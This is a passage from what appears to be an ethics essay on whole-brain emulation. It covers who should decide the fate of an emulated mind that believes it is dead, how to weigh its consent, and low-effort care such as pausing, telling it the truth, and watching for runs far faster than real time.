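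They should also set a date for a decision, because pausing the emulation indefinitely is almost the same as deleting it, except that nobody has to take responsibility. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg asking whether people should store emulations indefinitely, and Live Science reports his doubt about whether scientists may store a damaged one while they try to make a better version.

The operators should not make the final decision alone, because they might want to keep a valuable emulation running or get rid of a troublesome one. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops work because it no longer sees the value. If the emulation withdraws its request after the operators have adjusted it, they are not the right people to judge whether they have cured it or only stopped it from asking. Bradley and Saad doubt that consent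 counts for much when the people who want it have shaped the mind that gives it.

Chomanski considers licences for people who create emulations, monitoring, and punishment for abuse, but points out that self-interested people would also run these systems. He finds little solid evidence that the boards that review human research protect its subjects. He prefers to let emulations earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, so that they can leave a bad agency. This would not help an emulation that has no income and thinks it is dead. He sees a similar difficulty with emulations of animals, and suggests that outsiders could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this could give the outsiders a reason to want abuse.

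Another of his suggestions fits this case better. If an emulation is the same person as the original, people could arrange their own protection before the scan. The volunteer could do this even if she doubted she would survive. She could name someone independent of the operators, give that person access to the records, and write down what she would want if her emulation said it was dead.

### What follows for care

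The operators can look after the emulation before they settle whether its request has authority. In the worked figures, only a trusted reassurance brings the probability of distress down to 5%, and the discovery of a fault leaves it at 30% or higher. Bradley and Saad compare such cases to patients in comas who are probably conscious. It would be wrong to put these patients in states that would harm them if they were conscious, even if they turned out not to be. They also argue that it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that a human emulation's interests matter as much as an ordinary person's, and that even a 1% risk of serious harm is far higher than people accept from airlines.

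Most of this care would take little effort. The operators could connect a body before finding out whether the lack of one is the cause, as long as they disconnect it if it makes things worse. They could tell the emulation truthfully what it is, what they are testing and that the pause is available. They could let it write to people who knew the volunteer. They should make as few copies as the tests allow and keep each run short. They should keep watching for signs of distress even if the emulation says after a repair that it feels well.

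They also have to keep track of how much time passes for the emulation. Linssen and Koene point out that, with enough computing power, an emulation can run many times faster than real time. If the operators left this one running at a hundred times normal speed from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, it would spend more than eight months alone without a body. They should pause it whenever nobody is there to answer it.
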